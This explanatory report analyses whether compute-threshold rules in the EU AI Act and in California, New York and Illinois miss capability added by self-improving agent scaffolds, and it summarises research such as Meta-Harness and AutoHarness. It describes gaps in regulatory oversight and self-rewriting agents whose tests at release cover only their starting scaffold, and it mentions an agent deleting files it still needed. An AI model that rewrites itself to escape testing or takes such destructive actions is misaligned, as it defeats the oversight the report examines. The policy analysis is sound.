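# Do compute-based AI rules miss capability gained from self-improving scaffolds?

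## Training compute, scaffolds and the two ways a rule can miss

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a legal rule puts duties on an AI model's developer. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set one at 10^26. Above the threshold, a developer typically has to tell the regulator about the model and report on how it tests the model for dangerous abilities and guards it against theft.

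A trained model can become more capable when someone improves the software around it, called a scaffold, and AI systems now do part of this work themselves. The work can be done without adding to the model's training compute. Compute-based rules are based on the assumption that training largely determines what a model can do, which was a fair description of the field for some years. How much scaffold improvements matter for the law depends on the numbers involved and on who makes the improvements.

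### Counting the operations

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training gradually adjusts until the model predicts text well. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce the weights. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares this total to the distance a car travels. A chip's operations per second would then be the car's speed.

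Developers usually estimate this total with a formula short enough to work by hand. Text reaches a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2 FLOP. Training then needs a second pass, backwards through the network, to work out how each parameter should change, and this pass costs about twice as much as the first, so 4 FLOP. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

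C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked the formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The formula gave 3.8×10^25 FLOP, about 6 per cent less than the 4.06×10^25 FLOP from a detailed calculation.

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", in which only part of the network runs for any given token. For these models, N should count only the active parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists a model called Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and 17 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 1.3×10^24 FLOP for its training using active parameters. Using all 400 billion would give about 4×10^25, which would put the model above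 the European threshold instead of below it.

For a model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues put the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 chip near 10^15 FLOP per second and say that training usually achieves 20 to 60 per cent of the peak. At 40 per cent, about 2,600 H100s would complete the training in 100 days.

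This model is 10 per cent below the European threshold, a gap too small for the measurement to resolve. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for model providers accept an estimate that the provider judges accurate to within 30 per cent. A reported 9×10^24 could therefore represent a true figure anywhere from 6.3×10^24 to 1.17×10^25. Published figures are even less precise because they do not all include the same stages of training. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small model, states that its comparison figures are estimates covering different stages for different models. The figure for its own model leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises on tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts.

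### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers want to regulate risk, but nobody can measure the risk of a model that does not exist yet. Training compute can at least be estimated beforehand, because large runs are expensive and developers plan them carefully. Heim and Koessler (2024) put the chip rental for a run of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million in *Training Compute Thresholds*, which makes the case for compute at length. Because of this expense, a high threshold also exempts universities and small firms. After the run, a cloud provider can confirm how many chips ran and for how long without seeing the data or the model's design. Compute is also harder to game than a test score, since with methods held fixed, a developer who cuts compute gets a weaker model.

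These conveniences would matter little if compute did not track capability, but so far it has, loosely. By training many models of different sizes, researchers found regularities, called scaling laws, in which prediction error falls as compute rises. Models with lower error also tend to perform better on real tasks. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, finds the same trend in benchmark results, but the data leave out many of the best models of the time, including OpenAI's o1, because there was no estimate of their compute. The evidence for the trend is therefore weakest for the models a regulator would care about most.

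The link also appears to have weakened. When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, the initial phase of training on large bodies of text took 90 to 99 per cent of all training compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research group Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind. Later phases have since become larger and more productive. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which it believes is the same model with further training in reasoning and more time to think. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 48 to 77 per cent, and the extra training probably used less than a tenth of the original run's compute. OpenAI has not published the figures, so the comparison rests on a guess about how o1 was made, but the 29-point gain is large enough to allow for considerable error in that guess.

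Heim and Koessler concede most of this. They say that compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk, but that none of these correlations is tight, which makes compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They defend compute thresholds as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations of those models should then determine what safeguards the developer needs. Because compute is a crude measure that is easy to apply, it suits light obligations such as notification and testing, while more burdensome obligations should wait for a better measure. They point to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then studies the site in depth.

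The argument answers the common complaint that some high-compute models are harmless, because a closer look will release any harmless models the filter catches. It doesn't cover the opposite error. If the filter lets a dangerous model through, nobody examines it more closely unless some other trigger (the fact that brings a model, system or company under a duty) applies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, therefore recommends using training compute as "a floor, not a ceiling". High compute can put a model in a stricter tier, but low compute cannot keep it out of one.

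Heim and Koessler considered improvements made after training. They advised regulators to set the compute threshold by looking at finished products such as ChatGPT rather than raw models, and perhaps to leave a margin for better techniques in the future. They also expected such techniques to have limits, and thought it unlikely that an enhanced model would overtake models trained with orders of magnitude more compute. The filter argument depends heavily on that forecast, which they made in 2024, before reasoning models and elaborate software agents became widespread.

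### What a scaffold does

A base model is the trained model with its weights fixed. The scaffold is the software around it: prompts, tools, memory, code that decides what happens next, and checks on the result. Recent papers also call it a harness. The model and scaffold together make a working system. The border between them is a matter of convention. Heim and Koessler note that there is no common definition, and they count the weights and source code as the model and everything beyond those as the system.

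For example, suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and its owner asks the bare model to fix the fault. The model receives only the complaint and whatever code the owner pastes in, and it outputs a correction. It cannot open another file or run the program, so if the fault lies in a file the owner left out, the correction is a guess.

The same model could instead run in a scaffold. The software searches the shop's code for everything that involves payments and adds those files to the prompt. It applies the model's correction to a copy of the program and runs the tests. Two tests fail, so the software sends the error messages back to the model for another attempt. The third correction passes, and only that one reaches the owner. The model's weights have not changed, and the scaffold has added nothing to the training compute.

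Epoch AI's commercial example is Anthropic's Claude Code, which makes the Claude model a far better coding assistant by connecting it to tools and databases. Anthropic both trains the model and builds the scaffold, but often different firms do the two jobs. A person or company that builds a system on a model someone else trained is called a downstream developer. Since a scaffold is mostly code and text, a language model can write one. In a self-improving scaffold, an AI system repeatedly rewrites and tests the scaffold, keeps the changes that raise its score, and doesn't change the model's weights.

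### Systems gain and inference gain

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, group such improvements under the name "non-model gains", meaning gains that do not come from a better base model. Two of their categories matter here. (A third, asset gain, comes from giving a model restricted resources such as classified data.)

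Systems gain is the capability that tools, scaffolds and similar enhancements add after standard training. The main example Goemans and colleagues give is Big Sleep, a Google system that joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger. It became the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the people responsible for fixing it. They also include fine-tuning for a narrow purpose, which is a slightly awkward fit. Unlike adding a scaffold, fine-tuning changes the weights and uses training compute, which a threshold rule can at least in principle count.

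Inference gain comes from using more inference compute, the operations a finished model performs each time it runs. A model can reason for longer, or make many attempts from which the system picks or assembles the best answer. Goemans and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting, using a method that repeatedly combines the model's own attempts. They add that inference can substitute for training only "within limits".

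Running a model requires only the forward pass, which takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. The model with 100 billion active parameters therefore uses around 2×10^15 FLOP on an answer of 10,000 tokens. A thousand attempts at the same problem use 2×10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the 9×10^24 FLOP used to train it. Even if a rule added this inference compute to the training total, the total would barely change.

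In practice the two gains mix. The scaffold that repaired the shop's program supplied tools, which is systems gain, and ran three attempts instead of one, which is inference gain. This makes it hard to assign a model a single level of capability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that testers report a curve of capability against inference compute instead of a single score, since results depend on how much compute the model gets and how the test allocates it. A threshold in training FLOP uses one number per model, which doesn't reflect where on that curve people will use the model.

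### A missed model and a missed system

The complaint that compute rules "miss" capability covers two different failures, and the debate often merges them.

Suppose the developer of the 9×10^24 model adds efficient reasoning training, lets the model think for longer, and finds that it now matches rivals trained with 3×10^25. The European threshold still doesn't cover it, although the full set of duties applies to models that perform no better. This is a missed model, one that falls below the threshold but performs like models above it. Better algorithms can produce the same outcome without a scaffold.

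Now suppose a different model is trained with 5×10^25 FLOP. The law covers it, and its developer notifies the regulator and tests it. A start-up then buys access to the model, spends some months building a scaffold, and sells a system that finds software flaws the developer's tests gave no hint the model could find. The threshold covers the model but not the system, which is stronger than anything the developer tested. The start-up trained nothing, so it has no training compute for a rule to count. Goemans and colleagues describe this kind of case, in which a third party's coding assistant or general agent far outperforms its base model. They think the system's provider should then take at least some responsibility for the risk. Product liability or consumer law may already apply to that provider, but for reasons unrelated to compute.

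Claude Code shows that training compute is a poor measure of what a product can do, but it does not show that anything falls outside the law. If a threshold covers the model, and Anthropic tests the model inside the scaffold, the regulator learns about the stronger system. The evidence against a threshold comes from cases where the model is below it or where someone other than the model's developer builds the scaffold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI after training, accordingly treats the developer, deployer, user and scaffold-builder as separate parties, any of whom might be the source of the danger.

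The two kinds of miss also need different remedies. Lowering the European threshold to 5×10^24 would cover the 9×10^24 model but would not help with the start-up's system, whose base model was already over the threshold. Better elicitation, which means testing a model with good prompts, tools and scaffolds to find the most it can do, would help with the start-up's system if the developer's testers thought of something similar. It would not help with a model below the threshold, because nobody has to test it. Erben and colleagues wrote that the threshold could be undermined by post-training old base models with little compute or by rapid gains in algorithmic efficiency, both of which produce missed models. They saw no sign of such post-training in 2025 and worried more about efficiency gains.

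Which failure scaffolds mainly cause depends on how their benefit varies with the strength of the underlying model. Goemans and colleagues report an objection to their own thesis, that the striking demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, which suggests that the base model still limits capability. They answer that cheaper capability puts dangerous results within reach of more people even if the maximum capability stays the same. If the objection is right, it helps a compute threshold only against the first failure. Complex scaffolds may well improve strong models more than weak ones, as Goemans and colleagues think. In that case, the largest gains will tend to appear when companies the law does not cover use scaffolds on models it already covers.

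## What existing laws count as training compute

The main compute thresholds in enacted law are in the EU's AI Act and in state laws in California, New York and Illinois. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers the three state laws. All four laws chiefly count computation that changes a model's weights. They place their duties on the company that trained the model or put it on the market, so those duties usually don't apply to a company that builds a scaffold on someone else's model.

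| Law | Threshold | Who bears the duty | Later work that counts | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP | Provider that places the model on the EU market | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, private synthetic data | In force, with fines since August |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Developer that trained the model; more duties above $500 million revenue | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, "other material modifications" | In force |
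| New York RAISE Act | As California | As California | As California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As California | As California, with yearly audits for large developers | As California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

### The European presumption

The AI Act's strictest model rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

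A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate total compute before the main training run, since they reserve their chips in advance, and to keep monitoring it afterwards. A provider can contest the presumption, but it must prove that its model is well behind the leading models. It can't argue that its safeguards remove the risk, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of meeting the duties, not as an exemption from them. If the presumption stands, the provider must evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

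The amendments of 2026 did not change the threshold of 10^25, which remains in the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026. The Council and the Parliament adopted these amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in May, postponing the rules for high-risk systems, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole Act. Experts and EU governments had urged an update by April, with tens of models about to cross the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Since 2 August the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of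 turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

The basic rule is in *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front. The total includes computation for anything meant to make the model more capable before it is deployed, whether that is the initial training, later fine-tuning or the creation of synthetic data. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission asks providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and in particular anything that directly updates the parameters. Reinforcement learning therefore counts. So does generating private synthetic data, including data the developer discards. If a model writes 100 practice problems and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Synthetic data can add a lot to the total.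 Epoch AI estimates that it took about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training compute budget, although it calls phi-4 an extreme case.

The guidelines also let a provider leave out compute used for evaluations, for training reward models (which grade a model's attempts during reinforcement learning) and for training a larger model whose outputs the new one learns to imitate. Research is exempt too if it improves the model only through what people learn from it, such as experiments that lead engineers to a more efficient training method.

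### Designation below the threshold

A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still come under the full duties if the Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria. They start with the number of parameters, the training data and the compute (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex 13*), and later include the model's autonomy, "the tools it has access to" and its number of users (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

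A scaffold can matter legally here because an AI agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and the European Commission says in its FAQ that autonomy and tool use can be decisive when it designates that model. Suppose several start-ups find that the 9×10^24 model from the previous section can break into company networks once it has a good scaffold. The Commission could take this into account and designate the model. The duties would then fall on the company that trained the model, not the start-ups, from the moment the Commission informed that company of the decision. Someone must first notice the danger, however, since the provider of a model below the threshold has no duty to notify the Commission.

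### When a modifier becomes a provider

Downstream developers often fine-tune other companies' models, and the Act does not specify when this makes them providers of a new model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

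For the 9×10^24 model, a third is 3×10^24 FLOP. A modifier that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of a legal threshold instead. That threshold is 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk. Otherwise it is 10^23, the level at which the Commission generally considers a model to be general-purpose. The lower threshold has an odd result in this example, because a firm that couldn't estimate the original compute would have a limit of 3.3×10^22 FLOP, about 90 times lower than the limit for a firm that knew the true figure.

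The European Commission chose a relative test because training a large model on a given amount of text takes more compute than training a small one. A fixed limit would therefore cover minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones. Anyone who modifies a model with systemic risk takes on the full systemic-risk duties if the modification meets the test. For other models, the duties mostly concern documentation and copyright, and they apply only to the modification. Few modifications are large enough at present. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances".

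The test leaves a gap just below the threshold. If a second firm fine-tunes the 9×10^24 FLOP model with another 2×10^24 FLOP, the total training compute is 1.1×10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold. But the second firm has used less than a third of the original compute, so it probably isn't a provider, and the original developer need not count independent work by someone else. The Commission could still argue that the model had changed significantly, since the one-third figure is only indicative. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

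### The American statutes

The American threshold of 10^26 comes from President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the Illinois threshold to that order, which attached reporting requirements to models of that size. Epoch AI describes its method as a sum of pre-training and post-training compute, without synthetic data. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a 2026 order from the Trump administration set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models but left the compute figure to the director of the National Security Agency.

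California enacted a training compute threshold in September 2025. *California SB 53* (2025), included in AGORA's collection of AI laws, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one that is broadly trained and adaptable) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier model. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer could plausibly leave out the compute used to generate it, which the EU counts.

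The duties fall on a "frontier developer", a person who has trained or begun to train such a model and who has used or intends to use the necessary computing power. A start-up that downloads a model trained with 2×10^26 operations and fine-tunes it for a week has not itself used 10^26 operations. On the most natural reading, it is therefore not a frontier developer, even though the model it sells is over the threshold.

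Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Large frontier developers are those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

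New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Like SB 53, it binds only model developers, according to a comparison of state and international rules in *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS. Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes the three states' threshold definitions as "materially identical", so New York and Illinois count the same later work as California and use the same revenue test. The amended New York act and the Illinois act both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

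Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The yearly audits start in 2028 under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version that predates final passage. The auditor checks whether a large developer has complied with its duties and how good its internal controls are, but does not have to test what other companies have built on the developer's models.

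Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations, though Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions, which include this threshold. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both considerations favour training compute over a measure that depends on scaffolds other people may write later. The department can only advise the legislature, whereas the European Commission can change its threshold itself.

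### A scaffold search under each rule

Suppose a start-up uses an AI system to improve its scaffold automatically. The search tests 1,000 versions of the scaffold on 100 tasks each, and each test processes 100,000 tokens, for a total of 10 billion. The model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token when it runs, so the search costs

2 × 10^11 × 10^10 = 2 × 10^21 FLOP

This is 0.02 per cent of the European threshold and 0.002 per cent of the American one. In the EU, a modifier becomes a provider on using a third of the model's original training compute, which is about 1,500 times what this search used. Because training uses three times as much compute per token as running the model, a search would reach that third only if it processed as many tokens as the original training run, here 15 trillion. Even if the model's own developer ran the searches and had to count them,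 it would take 500 to raise the model's total from 9×10^24 to 10^25. Very long prompts use somewhat more compute than this formula estimates, but not nearly enough to change the result.

The European rules do not count the start-up's search, because it changes no weights and uses no training compute. The European Commission distinguishes modifying a model from integrating it into a system.

The case is less clear if the model's developer runs the search before release. The Commission's general rule covers all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and none of its listed exemptions quite fits. The scores determine which version is kept, so the search is not purely diagnostic, and its benefits don't depend on humans learning anything. The best reason to exclude it is that the search improves the system without changing the model. If the developer later trained the model on private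 transcripts of the search, though, the compute used to generate them would count as synthetic data generation.

Under the American statutes, a scaffold might count as one of the "other material modifications", a term that SB 53 does not define. One argument for a broad reading is that the text in AGORA defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which describes an agent with tools at least as well as it describes a set of weights.

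The narrow reading is stronger. "Other material modifications" comes after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are both forms of training, and courts often interpret a general term at the end of a list by the specific items before it. The provision as a whole is also about how to add up the computing power with which a model was "trained". Elsewhere, the statute defines deployment to include making a model available for "combination with other software", which implies that the other software is not part of the model.

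Even the broad reading would make little difference, because a modification adds only the computing power used to make it, however much it improves the model. A scaffold that doubled a model's success rate at finding software flaws would add only the 2×10^21 operations of the search. The provision also covers only modifications that the developer applies, which excludes those made by an independent start-up.

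Two other parts of SB 53 affect scaffolds more in practice. A frontier developer must publish a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of its model, and the law sets no compute threshold for what counts as substantial. Large developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide this, so one could choose to count a major new scaffold as a substantial modification.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model "in combination with other software" only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. If a start-up's agent, with no meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack that caused more than $1 billion in damage, the frontier model inside it would probably have contributed materially. The model's developer would then have to report the incident, but the start-up would not, because it had not trained a model.

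### What the EU asks of a system builder

The AI Act also has rules for AI systems, which depend mainly on the system's purpose. These can bind the start-up directly, whatever the training compute of the model inside. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and harmful manipulation. It also lists high-risk uses, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and acting as a safety component in critical infrastructure. A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep logs, arrange human oversight and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus delayed these duties until December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's timeline.

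Transparency rules apply to systems that interact with people or generate content. The European Commission adopted its final guidelines on these rules in July 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). All remaining systems count as minimal risk and have no obligations under the Act. According to the Commission, the estimate when it drafted the law was that 85 per cent of systems would be in this group.

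A start-up that sells an agent for finding software flaws would probably have no duties beyond transparency, because none of the high-risk uses above depends on how good a system is at finding flaws. A much weaker system would be high-risk if it were intended as a safety component in a power grid.

Scaffold changes matter more when the AI system is already high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it rebrands or substantially modifies it, or if it gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose. Because the rule covers changes to the whole system, rewriting the scaffold could count as a substantial modification even if the weights stay the same. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidance on what counts as substantial, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). That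 guidance will matter for scaffolds that rewrite themselves after sale. The Commission expects providers to anticipate how their high-risk systems will evolve, and a substantial modification may require a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements.

In one case, a system builder can also acquire a model provider's duties without training anything. Suppose a developer outside the EU clearly forbids the use of its model there, but a start-up still builds the model into a product it sells in the EU. The European Commission would consider the start-up the model's provider. If the developer had trained the model with 5×10^25 FLOP, the start-up would face the full systemic-risk duties, whether its scaffold was a sophisticated agent or a simple chat window.

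## How a scaffold is improved automatically, and what the experiments gained

The start-up's search for a better scaffold adds very little to the training compute counted under the law. It follows a method that researchers developed mostly in 2026. In published experiments, overall benchmark scores rose by anywhere from under 2 points to about 40 on a 100-point scale, and scores on some small groups of tasks rose much more. Much of the variation depends on how good the scaffold was at the start and whether the final score comes from tasks the search had already used.

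### From a failed run to new code

In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a model called MiniMax M2.5 in a bare scaffold on a task from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 jobs that an agent does at a computer's command line. The model had to count the tokens in part of a dataset and write the number to a file. It explored the dataset at length but finished without writing the file, so it failed the automatic check.

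The system had saved a trace of the attempt (every message, command and result). It grouped this failure with others that had the same cause and passed a summary to a language model. The model proposed changing the scaffold's opening instructions to tell the agent to create a first version of the required file as early as possible and improve it later. The system tested the changed scaffold on all the tasks and kept the change because the model running in it passed more of them. If the score had fallen, the system would have logged the change and continued from the old scaffold. With the final scaffold, MiniMax M2.5 worked out the count, wrote the file and read it back before stopping.

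Diagnosis is harder than this example suggests, because a failure may come from the scaffold, bad luck or a limit of the model. Two Google researchers, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), offer a test in their framework, *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*. The scaffold is at fault if the run fails because an editing tool rejected the format, even though the model identified the right fix in its reasoning or solved the task on one retry. If the tools work and every attempt still fails on the substance, rewriting the scaffold is unlikely to help, and the system should spend its effort elsewhere.

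### What the search maximises

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, state the goal as a formula:

H* = arg max over H of E[r(τ, x)]

Here x is a task, τ is the trace a fixed model M produces when it attempts x inside scaffold H, and r is the score for that trace, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. E is the average over all tasks of the relevant kind and over the model's own randomness, since a model can pass a task once and fail it the next time. H* is the scaffold with the highest average score. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) uses the same definition and examines where such gains come from by giving the model repeated attempts at each task.

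A search can only estimate this average, because it scores each candidate on a few dozen or a few hundred tasks. The candidate with the highest score wins partly by luck. If 60 equally good scaffolds each had an even chance of passing each of 100 tasks, the luckiest would typically pass 61 or 62. Luck has less effect on real tasks, because a model reliably passes or fails many of them, but a scaffold can also fit the quirks of the particular tasks used in the search. Testing the winner on tasks the search never used guards against both problems.

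Shah and Kathrotia add two constraints to the formula. The scaffold must stay within a token budget for each task and do no worse than the original on separate validation tasks. They cite an experiment in which an unrestricted search scored best on its own tasks but gained almost nothing on different benchmarks and more than doubled the tokens used per task.

The search can change nearly every part of the scaffold. It may reword prompts, add a tool or alter how an existing one reports errors. It may change the memory, for example by shortening old results so that they don't crowd out new ones. It may also change the control flow, such as how many steps the agent gets and what happens when it repeats a failing command. For verification, it can add a check that the agent's work must pass before the agent can finish.

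*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (Seong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also counts the choice of model as part of the scaffold. A search that can change the model could raise its score by switching to a stronger one, so the gain would no longer measure what the scaffold adds. The experiments below hold the model fixed.

### The earlier systems

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) starts with an "improver", a short program that uses a language model to improve solutions to a problem. The program then takes its own code as the problem:

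I_t = I_(t−1)(û, I_(t−1), L)

Improver t − 1 receives its own code, the language model L and a scoring function û, and produces improver t. The scoring function measures how well an improver improves solutions to other tasks, on the theory that a program good at this will also be good at improving itself.

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* is partly named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Practical software cannot produce such proofs, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine as replacing them with tests. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) explains that the system keeps an archive of coding agents, picks some as parents and has them modify their own code to produce new agents. The archive lets the search return to an earlier variant when a line of development stalls. The agents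 cannot change how the system maintains the archive or selects parents.

Both systems finish their search before anyone uses the result. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. A regulator that tested such an agent on release would test only its starting scaffold.

### Meta-Harness

Lee and colleagues had a strong coding agent improve the scaffolds and imposed very little structure on how it worked. Their proposer, the agent that writes new scaffolds, is Anthropic's Claude Code running the Opus 4.6 model. It can read the code, scores and traces of every scaffold tried so far, and it decides for itself which of these to read. A typical run tests about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds and takes a few hours. Lee and colleagues think this approach became practical only around early 2026, when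 coding agents improved sharply.

Access to the raw traces made the largest difference. In one text-classification experiment, a proposer given only code and scores produced scaffolds with a median accuracy of 34.6 per cent. Adding written summaries of the runs raised the median to 34.9 per cent, while full access to the traces raised it to 50.0 per cent.

The main classification experiment used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on three datasets. The search tried 40 scaffolds, and the selected one averaged 48.6 per cent accuracy on test examples kept out of the search, against 40.9 for the best hand-designed scaffold. Accuracy at predicting criminal charges from case descriptions rose from 29 to 45 per cent, but accuracy on a chemistry dataset fell from 16 to 14. On nine further datasets not used in the search, the selected scaffold led the same hand-designed one by 2.9 points,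 down from 7.7 on the original three.

In mathematics, the scaffold looked for solved problems that might help with a new one. The search tested 109 scaffolds on 250 olympiad-level problems. The best one raised average accuracy on 200 unseen problems from 34.1 to 38.8 per cent across five models, four of which weren't used in the search. A scaffold found with one model can therefore help others, although most of this gain didn't require searching for a scaffold. A standard keyword lookup over the same collection of solved problems gave 3.4 of the 4.7 points.

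On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the search started from two strong public scaffolds. Opus 4.6's score rose from 74.7 per cent with the better of them to 76.4, and the smaller Haiku 4.5's rose from 33.7 to 37.6. These results are the least reliable, because the same 89 tasks were used for both the search and the final score. Lee and colleagues defend this as standard practice on a small and expensive benchmark, and they checked the code for hints copied from particular tasks. But 1.7 points is only one or two tasks out of 89. In the log of one search run, the starting scaffold scored 64.4 per cent, well below the 74.7 on the public leaderboard, so a small lead over a leaderboard figure could easily come from a difference in test conditions.

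The leaderboard also shows that choosing a good scaffold raised the score much more here than searching for a better one. Opus 4.6 scored 58.0 per cent in Claude Code. A developer could have gained about 17 points by switching to the public scaffold that the search started from, and the search then added fewer than 2.

In the logged run, the first six candidates all scored below the starting scaffold. The proposer worked out that the first two shared a rewritten cleanup prompt, which had led the agent to delete files it still needed. The seventh candidate, the best of the run, left the existing code alone and added about 80 lines that collect facts about the computer, such as its files and programming languages, and put them in the first prompt. This saved the two to four steps that agents usually take to find them.

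Lee and colleagues report that a single evaluation in their most demanding setting can produce up to 10 million tokens of records. Sixty such evaluations make 600 million tokens. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, which needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, that comes to

2 × 10^11 × 6 × 10^8 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP

This is about 6 per cent of the cost of the start-up's imagined search, not counting the proposer's own reading and writing.

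In a later comparison on unseen tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini both did the tasks and rewrote the scaffold, with no stronger model proposing changes. *Causal Improvement Graph for Agentic Harness Optimization* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces published results in which Meta-Harness raised the model's score from 45.3 to 54.7 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source software. The score rose from 36.7 to 40.4 on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps for things like payments and music, and from 17.6 to 23.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The paper's own method links each change to the evidence and hypothesis behind it, so that later rounds can build on earlier findings. It raised the average over the three benchmarks from 33.0 to 44.6.

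### Models that write their own scaffolds

Google DeepMind's *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, March 2026) had already shown that a fairly small model could write useful scaffold code for itself. Illegal moves had accounted for 78 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a chess competition between AI models. In *AutoHarness*, the model wrote a program that checks each move and prompts the model for another if it is illegal. The model then revised this checker using feedback from the game that showed its errors, taking 14.5 rounds on average. The final checkers let through no illegal moves in test runs of 145 games.

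Across 16 one-player games, the checker raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average reward from 0.673 to 0.745, above the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.707. In 16 two-player games, Flash with the checker beat Pro in 56 per cent of matches and lost 38 per cent. Lou and colleagues built a separate checker for each game and tested it on new runs of that same game. They had also removed hints about legal moves from some games, which left more for a checker to do.

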